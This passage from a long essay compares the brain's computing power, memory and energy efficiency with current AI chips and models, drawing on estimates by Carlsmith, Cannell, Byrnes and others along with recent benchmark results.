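The chip's skipping of zeros isn't comparable to the way Carlsmith's estimate leaves out inactive synapses. The chip's feature works on zeros that stay in the same places, and it gains perhaps a factor of two. In a brain, the active synapses change from moment to moment. At 0.3 impulses per second, only about one synapse in 3,000 receives an impulse in any given millisecond, so leaving out the rest gains a factor of thousands.

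A peak rating also applies only when the arithmetic circuits never wait for data. NVIDIA says the Spark can run AI models with up to 200 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, and they correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses. At 4 bits each, 200 billion of them fill 100 gigabytes. A language model that uses all its parameters does about two operations with each one to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. At its peak rating, the Spark could therefore do the arithmetic for 2,500 tokens per second. But it must also read all 100 gigabytes from memory for each token, which takes more than a third of a second, so a single user gets fewer than three tokens per second.

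One way engineers get around this is to build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. According to *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 Hits 5GHz With Neural Fusion Gaming* (Killian, 2026), Qualcomm's new phone chip can run models with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. With 4-bit parameters, the phone has to read only 1.5 gigabytes per token and could produce more than 50 tokens per second, but its arithmetic circuits would still be idle more than 99% of the time.

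### Room for the synapses

At one byte per synapse, a computer would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes) to store the strengths of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

| | Phone chip | DGX Spark | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices needed to hold 100 terabytes | 4,167 | 782 | 348 |
| Devices needed to hold 1,000 terabytes | 41,667 | 7,813 | 3,473 |
| Time for each device to read its whole memory once | 0.28 seconds | 0.47 seconds | 0.015 seconds |

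A Spark that matches one brain in arithmetic can hold less than 1% of a brain in memory. The mismatch is greater for Rubin, which can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 18 brains but can store at most a third of 1% of one brain's synapses.

One byte per synapse may also be too little. In an artificial network with a regular layout, the position of a number in memory shows which two units it connects. The brain's wiring is irregular, so a faithful copy would have to record where each synapse leads. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, which would raise the total to between five and six bytes per synapse. Since most connections in the brain are short, a more efficient code could probably save some of that space.

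The reading times matter because a computer has to fetch a synapse's strength before using it. By the last section's estimates, impulses reach 10^13 to 10^15 synapses per second in the whole brain. If each strength takes up one byte, a single Rubin could fetch 1.9 × 10^13 per second, which is enough for the low estimate but only about a fifth of the middle one, 10^14. The Spark could fetch 2.7 × 10^11 per second, and even the low estimate is nearly 40 times that.

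This shortage disappears once there are enough devices to hold the network, because each device adds its own bandwidth. The 348 Rubins that hold 100 terabytes can together read almost 7 × 10^15 bytes per second, several times the high figure. The 782 Sparks can read about 2 × 10^14, twice the middle figure. So memory capacity is the tightest limit on running a single brain-sized network, and enough devices to hold it can do far more arithmetic than the network can use.

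Cannell gives a geometrical reason why chips have ended up this way. Chips are flat because a thick block of circuits would be too hard to cool. If engineers make every feature on a chip half as wide, four times as many transistors fit on it, but at most twice as many wires fit between the chip and its memory. Arithmetic capacity therefore tends to grow faster than memory bandwidth. The latest iPhone chip fits this pattern. Apple (2026) advertises double the AI processing power of its predecessor but only 50% more memory bandwidth.

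Chips have some very fast memory right beside the arithmetic circuits, but it holds only a tiny fraction of what main memory holds. Cannell argues that, for a given amount of energy, a designer must choose between a small, fast memory and an enormous, slow one. He thinks the brain evolved the enormous, slow kind, and that this was the better option because a learning machine needs room to store what it has learned.

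### Cannell's thousand processors

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that one graphics processor from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the speed of a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Storing the network would therefore take about 1,000 processors, which together could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

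The copies can share processors because they all have the same connection strengths. Fetching a strength from memory is slower than applying it to a copy's signals, so a processor fetches each strength once and applies it to the signals in all 1,000 copies in turn before fetching the next. Running one copy alone would take just as many processors and leave nearly all their arithmetic circuits idle.

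Fetching connection strengths from memory also uses energy. Cannell put a brain-sized network at 10^15 bits and the distance from a large processor to its memory at about 3 centimetres. Moving all those bits that far once takes about 3,000 joules, so 100 passes per second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this because each strength stays in its synapse. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than strengths.

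The same calculation for current chips starts with the 348 Rubins that can hold 10^14 synapses. Together they provide 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic, which would be enough for about 6,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. This is an overestimate, because Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 is based on skipping every silent synapse. Copies that share synaptic strengths can't easily do that, since a synapse that is silent in one copy may be active in another.

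A more careful estimate assumes that the chips work through every synapse in every copy at each step. Each Rubin can read its whole memory 67 times per second. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, it can do about 900 operations, or 450 multiplications each followed by an addition. The group could therefore run about 450 copies, each updated every 15 milliseconds. That is roughly the speed of a brain, although such long steps would blur the timing of impulses. With 10^15 synapses, the group would need 3,473 chips but could still run about 450 copies, because that number depends only on the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth.

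Cannell's conclusion still broadly holds after five years of progress, but with about a third as many processors running about half as many copies. The 348 chips would use about 870 kilowatts, or nearly 2 kilowatts per copy, about a hundred times what a brain uses.

A real machine would also need to store the state of every neuron in each copy. At one byte per neuron, 450 copies of 10^11 neurons would need another 45 terabytes of memory, which would take nearly half as many chips again. Neurons stored on different chips would also have to exchange signals. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for a Rubin chip's link to others in its rack, less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth, and 0.45 terabytes per second for its connection to the wider network.

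Learning is a bigger difficulty, because copies that keep learning from different experiences end up with different connection strengths and can no longer share one stored set. Engineers can store small differences compactly, but 450 copies that differed as much as 450 people do would need up to 450 times the memory.

The number of minds a given stock of chips could support depends heavily on whether copies can share a stored network. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits, enough for 700,000 brains on the middle estimate. But its 12,000 terabytes of graphics memory would hold only 12 to 120 separate networks with as many synapses as a brain. If 450 copies shared each network, the site could run about 5,000 to 50,000 copies.

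*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) uses projections of the world's AI chips as one of two ways to estimate how many person-like AI systems there will be. Shiller cautions that counts of basic operations depend heavily on how much of the hardware is in use and on how one interprets the numbers. He still thinks a shortage of computing is unlikely to limit the number of such systems. He could be right even if brain-sized networks remain expensive, because these systems need not be that large.

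### Whether intelligence needs a byte for every synapse

The memory comparison assumes that a machine needs as many stored numbers as the brain has synapses. The brain's synapses are enough for human intelligence but, as with Carlsmith's old bridge, that doesn't show that a machine would need so many. If many neurons duplicate one another's work, as some recordings suggest, a program could store the shared part once. Some synapses also do jobs that a desktop computer doesn't need to do, such as keeping a body upright.

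The best evidence for a smaller requirement comes from language models. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. Models of this size write working software and answer questions on more subjects than any one person knows. At one byte per parameter, a model this large fits in the memory of four Rubins or eight Sparks. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks efficient software could work with much less.

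On the other side, Cannell's essay estimates how much information a person's senses take in over a lifetime, compressed as far as possible without losing much. The result is close to the number of bits the brain's synapses can store. He thinks this is probably not a coincidence, because a learning machine has to store at least its own history. Large-brained primates, elephants and whales also live 40 years or more, as one would expect if memory filled up with experience.

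The match in bits seems to be weak evidence, because both estimates are rough and people do not keep a nearly complete record of what they have seen. The pattern across species is more suggestive, although long-lived animals might have large brains for other reasons. Language models do not settle the question either. They do a great deal with relatively few parameters, but they do not yet do everything people do, and nobody knows how many parameters the rest would take. The synapse count probably overstates the memory that human-level intelligence needs. If it is a thousand times too high, one Spark has enough memory to match a brain with 10^14 synapses. If it is ten times too high, matching that brain would take 79 Sparks.

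### Counting links instead of arithmetic

Some researchers prefer to compare brains and computers by traversed edges per second. An edge is a link between two points in a network, and a computer traverses it by looking up where it leads. In the standard test, a computer starts at one point of a huge random network, visits all its neighbours, then all of theirs, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The test involves hardly any arithmetic, so it measures how quickly a machine can find scattered items in memory and pass them between its processors.

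This is closer to what impulses do in a brain, which is why AI Impacts used the measure for its estimate in the last section that a brain traverses 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 edges per second. A chip's memory bandwidth roughly limits how many links it can follow per second. For each link, the chip reads an address of about 8 bytes and then fetches the record at that address. The record may need only a byte or two, but memory delivers data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so each link uses about 40 bytes of bandwidth.

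At that rate a Rubin could follow at most about 5 × 10^11 links per second, and a brain would equal between 40 and 1,250 Rubins. A Spark could follow about 7 × 10^9, so a brain would equal between 3,000 and 90,000 Sparks. One Spark equals one brain when the comparison uses 4-bit FLOP/s instead.

AI Impacts converted links into FLOP/s by multiplying by 500 to 600. The equivalent multiplier for Rubin, at 8 bits, is about 36,000. Applying it to the brain would give 7 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 60 to 70 times the AI Impacts figures. The brain has not changed in the meantime, so the increase only reflects how far chip makers have favoured arithmetic over links. It makes more sense to compare links directly, without converting them to FLOP/s.

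But comparing links can favour the brain unfairly. A brain's links are physical fibres, so an impulse reaches the other end without looking anything up, and a brain can follow only the links it has. Someone given a printed list of connections in an unfamiliar network would follow about one per second at best, and even a cheap phone would be hundreds of millions of times faster at this task.

The best measure of a chip's speed depends on the program it runs. A program that simulates the brain impulse by impulse has to follow irregular links, so traversed edges per second are a good guide to how fast it will run. Language models store their connection strengths in large regular tables and work through them in order, which suits chips much better, so FLOP/s and bandwidth are better guides to their speed. AI engineers favour regular networks partly because they run fast on the chips available.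 Nobody has shown whether such networks can learn everything that a brain's irregular wiring can, or how much larger they would have to be to do it.

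## What software and training add

A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few ticks of its clock. It can also get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, but this takes orders of magnitude more work. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives this example and also describes a programmer's attempt to reproduce the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, perfectly on a PC. The console's clock ticked about 3 million times per second, and the programmer needed a PC running at 3 billion. Less exact imitations had played the same games on PCs running at 25 million.

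Better software can also speed up learning. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. A figure in FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to ability unless we know which program is running. Most of the argument about small machines and brains is about how good the best possible program could be.

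### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one good gaming PC from January 2023, with NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes people already know how to build such a system and have had about three years to make it efficient. Nobody knows how to build one yet, so he is estimating what the hardware would allow.

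Byrnes follows Carlsmith's method but chooses lower values. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher count assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He thinks 0.1 impulses per second is a better guess than 1, and he allows one FLOP per synaptic operation. This gives 10^13 FLOP/s, which he rounds up to a cautious limit of 10^14. The card can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, because a program could use the brain's learning method directly, as the laptop multiplies directly, without imitating neurons. He says he offers no justification for that factor.

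His memory estimate starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that it would fit into 100 gigabytes and still hold a hundred times as much knowledge of words and facts as any person. A person's knowledge of words and facts would then take up about 1 gigabyte. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times per second.

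In 2024 Byrnes raised this estimate to 100 gigabytes, about four times the card's own memory, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his odds the same because he had left some slack in his other guesses. He also thinks people use only a little of what they know in any one thought, which is why they often need a reminder to recall something.

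The memory estimate seems to be the weakest part of Byrnes's case. It depends on a guess about how much more GPT-3 knows than a person, and it measures what an adult has learned. Byrnes accepts that a learner may need far more memory, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations before it finds out which are true.

### Yudkowsky's much smaller computer

In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a human one, at human speed, on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers could do it on a home computer from 1995, though they might need a hundred or a thousand years.

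Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim, and he repeats an objection to the first. A program that watches video has to do at least a few operations on every pixel. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second has over 9 million pixels per second, and a 286 ran at only about 10 million clock cycles per second. This rules out matching human sight on a 286, but it leaves open whether the chip could do the thinking, since blind people think perfectly well.

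Memory is a harder problem. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes, which would hold the plain text of fewer than thirty books. The program would have to work out everything else it needed on a very slow processor, and many facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol or the route to Leeds, are hard to deduce. A home computer in 1995 usually had no more working memory than this, although its disk could hold hundreds of megabytes.

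Chess offers some support for Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes roughly checked this and found that a network of under 50 million parameters is enough, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he wasn't sure how much better. He found it conceivable that a brain no more powerful than a crow's would far outcompete people at science if designed for it. But the rules of chess fit on a page and everything that matters is on the board, so success at chess shows little about how much a scientist has to remember.

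### Cannell's case for the brain's software

Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the brain runs one general learning method, rather than the mess of special-purpose tricks Yudkowsky has described. He says this method evolved several times and that researchers had largely rediscovered it by the 1990s. On his account, ability depends mainly on how much computing goes into training. He reasons that humans have a primate brain scaled up about three times and a childhood about three times longer, so they get roughly ten times the training, and that this was enough to produce language.

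His main evidence is that OpenAI's language models became far more capable as the company scaled them up. This shows that scale matters a great deal, but not that the learning method is near the best possible. The volunteers achieved their 33-fold gain with no extra hardware, although some of their tricks may not work on large models.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay, arguing along Cannell's lines, objected that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would multiply the number of connections by at least ten, and updating them all 100 times per second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. The commenter also thought that memory bandwidth alone would require about 100 cards. Compressing the brain's knowledge into a few gigabytes wouldn't help, because a program usually needs more arithmetic to retrieve information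 that is stored more compactly.

Byrnes doubts that this penalty is large. He estimates that GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a word and learn from it, while the language areas of the cortex would do about 3 × 10^12 in the third of a second that a thought might take. GPT-3 uses a tenth as much, despite its compact storage. The commenter's own figures put the two about equal. Neither result fits a heavy penalty, but both depend on equating one pass through GPT-3 with one human thought, and GPT-3 made many mistakes that a person wouldn't.

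The 10^17 FLOP/s figure is for running the brain's own circuit on a chip poorly suited to it, while Byrnes asks about any program that does the same job. Cannell's side is probably right about the hardware if people are clever because they have so many connections, but a much smaller machine could be enough if they are clever because of how they learn.

### The arithmetic in a real model

Existing models show how much arithmetic some kinds of mental work actually take. Mistral AI, a French company, published the parameters of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. It has about 1.05 trillion of them, divided among 128 groups called experts. For each token the model uses four of these and one more that is always active, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which puts the active parameters at about 52 billion. Gerke, in *Large 4*, gives 49 billion. At two operations per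 active parameter, the lower figure gives:

2 × 49 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The assumed speed of 50 tokens per second is several times faster than most people read. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to look back over a long text. Even so, 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s is 0.5% of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and about 4% of the peak rating of a new phone chip. Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about 10 tokens per second. At that speed the model would need 10^12 FLOP/s, which was Moravec's 1974 figure for the whole brain.

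The model still won't run on a phone, because its parameters, at 8 bits each, take up about a terabyte, more than 40 times the memory of the best phones. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors.

Mistral's model is also not among the most capable. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* (2026) page gives it 26 points on an index that combines nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that index in October with 58, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Mistral's model shows that a useful assistant needs surprisingly little arithmetic per second, but not how much a system equal to a person would need.

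A model can also do better by working for longer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort the model uses. IT之家 reports that Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost of a task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The hardware and parameters can stay the same, so FLOP/s alone doesn't determine how capable even a single trained model is.

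### Models for a phone or a gaming PC

Google's Gemma 4 family, released in April 2026, includes two models small enough for phones (HotHardware, *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*). Lasn tested the larger of these, E4B, and two bigger models on a laptop (*What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, 2026). E4B passed all 14 checks on using software tools and wrote 9 of 10 small functions correctly. It did worse on precise work, getting 7 of 12 arithmetic and logic problems and 2 of 6 text-matching patterns right.

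Letting E4B write notes first raised its score on database queries from 5 out of 8 to 8. When the biggest model, with 26 billion parameters, wrote notes before programming, it fell from 10 correct functions in 51 seconds to 5 in 14 minutes. On the 87 checks that all three models took without notes, the biggest passed 84 and the smallest 80. The checks were mostly routine, so they are weak evidence of how the models would compare on hard work.

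A gaming PC can run larger models. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes tests of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters. One reader commented that a version compressed to about 4 bits per parameter fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and performs almost as well as the original. A 1-bit version needs less memory but gave mixed results.

Estimates of how far such models trail the best ones vary. In January 2026, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a model running on a $2,500 graphics card could match the best systems of six to twelve months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which the best open model that fits on one graphics processor scored 40 on the Artificial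 Analysis index, 23 points below the leader. That processor may well have been a data-centre chip, with far more memory than a gaming card.

A lag of six to twelve months now looks optimistic. In October, Artificial Analysis moved most of the weight in its index to questions that companies can't see in advance, and the leader's margin over the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. GLM 5.3 was tied that month for the highest score among models anyone could download. Epoch put it six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. A model that has to fit on one gaming card is probably further behind.

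Both ends of the gap are moving quickly, so it doesn't show a lack of progress in small models. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch's finding that the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls about 13 times per year. It also reports that the price of computing has fallen by hundreds of billions of times over 60 years, or about 1.5 times per year. Price wars between AI companies may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from better software and training.

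### Against human experts

Epoch used a score of 81.25%, while experts average roughly 70 to 80% on questions in their own fields. AI systems have therefore caught up with specialists on this kind of exam, and the price of matching them keeps falling. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best closed models succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours and that a computer can mark.

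AI systems do worse when people judge their work by the standards of a real job. FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, consists of 132 programming tasks from real projects, and the people who maintain each project judge whether they would accept the change. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced weeks earlier, scored 25.7%. The best model available to download scored 28%.

The volunteers' training contest allows a more direct comparison with people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that was already very fast. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that two older models made no improvement, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so they would have gained about 4% with the same money, though it called this figure very uncertain.

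In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in the companies' own research than test results suggest, because real work is messier than a test. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied.

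AI systems can still help people improve software even if they can't do the whole job. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

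### Running a mind and training one

All the FLOP/s figures so far are for running a finished system. Training it is a separate cost, counted in total operations. A person of about 32 has lived for 10^9 seconds, so on Carlsmith's central figure:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cannell estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over a 30-year lifetime. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That equals about 500 human lifetimes at the central figure of 10^24 FLOP per lifetime. Carlsmith's full range for the brain gives anywhere from 5 to 50,000 lifetimes.

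Training accounts for most of an AI system's computing, a much larger share than childhood takes of a person's. Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as one year of that engineer's work. The computing used to train Grok 4 would run one copy of Mistral Large 4, at 50 tokens per second, for about three million years.

So a small machine that runs a capable model depends on the very large one that trained the model. The training has to be done only once, because anyone with a copy of the parameters can use them. Byrnes thinks a system that learned as people do could be trained without such a large machine. At his limit of 10^14 FLOP/s, a lifetime of computation comes to 10^23 FLOP. A single RTX 4090 would need nearly 40 years for that, but a few dozen cards might do it in a year or so if they could share the work.

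### Learning from less

People also learn from far less text than language models do. Cannell estimates that a person processes about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, at 10 tokens per second. In 2023 he estimated that GPT-3 had trained on about 50 times as much and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000 times as much.

This comparison counts only words and thoughts, but people also see, hear and touch. If each eye sends the brain about 20 million bits per second, both eyes send more than 10^16 bits over 30 years. A thousand lifetimes of tokens, at about 16 bits per token, come to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. So people take in more raw data than GPT-4 did. But much of what the eyes send is repetition, and people born blind learn to reason and speak as well as anyone, so the extra data probably explains only a small part of the gap.

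Cannell's explanation is that brains and AI companies have different shortages. With the same amount of computing, a company can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data or train a model a hundred times smaller for far longer. Text is plentiful and memory is expensive, so companies choose the small model. Animals can grow synapses easily but have limited time to learn, so evolution favored the large one. If Cannell is right, AI systems could also learn from less data, but they would need much more memory.

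Byrnes thinks the brain has a better way of learning. He thinks people outperform AI systems mainly when they have to figure out how to do something new, and that storing more information wouldn't close that gap. One test would be to take a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses and train it on a single human lifetime of data. If it still learned much less than a person, that would support Byrnes's explanation.

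### Whether evolution counts as training

Some people object to counting only one lifetime's computing. A newborn's brain already has an elaborate structure, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so childhood may be only the last stage of training. One estimate in Cotra's report instead counts the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which it puts at about 10^41 FLOP, some 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4's training.

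The main argument against counting evolution is that very little of this could have reached the newborn. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of Mistral Large 4. People inherit something more like the program that trains a network than the trained network, and they have to learn things like English and algebra after birth. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce the parts that matter for intelligence by trial and error.

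But the size of the genome can't settle the question. A short answer can take an enormous search to find, as the prime factors of RSA-240 did, and evolution may have needed a vast number of attempts to find a good learning method. If so, evolution should be compared with all the experiments AI researchers have ever run, including the failures, not with one training run.

Language models also benefit from evolution without having to repeat it. Cannell describes training on the internet as a way of copying human minds, because the text records what people think. A model trained on it gets the results of evolved brains, and of centuries of schools and libraries, using only the computation needed to process the text. This may be why systems trained with around 10^26 FLOP can already pass exams in graduate-level science. Their reliance on human text also makes their success poor evidence of how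 much computation a machine would need to become that capable without it.

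## Whether the brain is near the physical limits on energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and how close that is to the physical minimum for the same work affects how much computers could improve after matching it. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell reasons that if the brain is about a million times less efficient than the practical limit, computers should improve about a million-fold after they match it, perhaps over two decades. If the brain is already close to the limit, most of the possible improvement will have been made by the time a machine matches it. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is very far from the limit and Cannell thinks it is close, partly because they mean different limits.

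### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must release heat, as Physics World recounts. A box holding a single particle can store one bit, with the particle in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the particle in the left half, whichever half it started in, so two possible arrangements become one. The total number of possible arrangements of the machine and its surroundings can't shrink, so the surroundings must end up with at least twice as many as before.

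Physicists express a number of arrangements, W, as an entropy, k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Doubling W adds k ln 2 to the entropy. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T. So the heat must satisfy:

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2

Body temperature is 310 kelvin, which gives:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

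This is so little heat that nobody managed to measure it for about fifty years. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first successful measurement. Physicists used a laser to give a tiny bead two resting places and tracked the bead as it moved between them.

The limit applies only to erasing information. If a machine adds two 8-bit numbers and throws away the originals, it turns 16 bits into about 8, so it must use at least the minimum energy for erasing about 8 bits. For a machine that erased nothing, that minimum would be zero. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, Bennett began studying in 1973 how to save energy by making more of a program's steps reversible.

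### How far above the limit the brain runs

Dividing 20 watts by Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, nearly seven million times the cost of erasing one bit. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts as an operation:

| Operation | Number per second | Joules each | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, high estimate | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 | 67,000 |
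| FLOP, central estimate | 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 | 6.7 million |
| Synaptic operation, middle estimate | 10^14 | 2 × 10^-13 | 67 million |
| FLOP, low estimate | 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 | 670 million |
| Nerve impulse (10^11 neurons at 0.3 per second) | 3 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^-10 | 220 billion |

The brain and its power supply are the same in every row. The ratios also rest on the assumption that each operation erases one bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers could erase up to 16 bits. If every operation erased 16, the central ratio would fall from 6.7 million to about 420,000.

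Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is close to this. He doesn't show a calculation in the 2021 passage, which Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, but the figure would be right if the brain's work were equivalent to erasing about 1.3 × 10^16 bits per second.

His reason was that neurons move a great many ions (electrically charged atoms) to send very little information. During an impulse, ions rush through the neuron's membrane. The cell then has to pump thousands of them back through the membrane at each stretch of fibre before it can fire there again.

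Measurements support him on where the brain's energy goes. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites research showing that neurons use most of their energy to pass signals across synapses, and that most of this goes on pumping ions back out of the receiving cell. In a 2021 energy budget for the human cortex, cited in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, Levy and Calvert found that communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation.

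If the same ratio held for the whole brain, and the brain used energy only for computation and communication, computation would use only about 0.56 watts of the 20. The central ratio would then fall from 6.7 million to about 190,000. But a brain can't think without internal communication, so leaving out the energy this uses makes the brain look more efficient than it is.

Evidence also suggests that evolution has kept the brain's energy use down. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes experiments on a synapse that relays signals from the eye. A larger current across this synapse would carry more information, but both larger and smaller currents carry less information per unit of energy than the natural one. The synapse therefore seems well tuned for a device that works by moving ions, though the experiments don't show whether moving ions is an efficient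 way to compute.

### Cannell's case that the brain is close

Cannell thinks kT ln 2 is the wrong standard, because no useful computer could run on so little energy per bit. Heat jostles the parts of a computer and can flip a stored bit. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless for storing information.

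The Landauer limit is just under 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Cannell puts the error rate at about 1% for a bit energy of 0.1 eV. At 1 eV, the formula gives about 10^-17. A large chip makes something like 10^19 switches per second, so it needs an error rate at least that low. Cannell therefore concludes that a reliable bit needs about 1 eV, some 50 times the Landauer limit.

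He applies the same price to wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, and charges one bit energy for every tile a signal crosses. This comes to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, where a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules. With lower voltages and elaborate error correction it might fall to 10. Wires in real chips use about this much. By his estimate the brain contains about a billion metres of fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, which carries around 10 bits per second:

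10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

The remaining energy is used at the synapses. Cannell thinks a synapse does something like an analogue multiplication, in which the size of a current represents a number. A current consists of separate charge carriers, and their number varies at random. A signal that averages N carriers typically varies by about the square root of N, or one part in the square root of N. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, and telling them apart requires a variation of no more than about one part in 256, so the signal needs about 256 × 256, or 65,000, carriers. Cannell raises this to 100,000 to allow for other noise. At up to 0.1 eV per carrier, 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second would take 0.1 to 1 watt.

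Wires and synapses together would then need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size. He notes that roughly 100,000 ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic transmission. Yudkowsky regards these ions as waste, while Cannell thinks a precise multiplication needs about that many.

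### Whether a synapse needs so many ions

Cannell's estimate depends on the synapse working at 8-bit precision. Each extra bit requires about four times as many carriers, so a multiplication at 5 bits, roughly the average for a synapse, would need a sixty-fourth as many as one at 8 bits. Cannell replies that synapses vary a lot in size and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy. That could be true, but his estimate then depends on how common those synapses are.

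DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, objects in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics doesn't require anyone to multiply with analogue currents. A digital multiplier that erased all 16 bits of two 8-bit numbers would have to release 0.32 eV, at 0.02 eV per bit. DaemonicSigil estimates that Cannell's analogue version uses about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much.

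The 0.32 eV bound isn't based on a design for an actual multiplier. An ordinary multiplier passes its numbers through hundreds of transistors and erases intermediate results, which takes far more energy than erasing the inputs once. So DaemonicSigil is right that Cannell's figure isn't a law of physics, but an engineer couldn't expect to get near 0.32 eV with ordinary parts.

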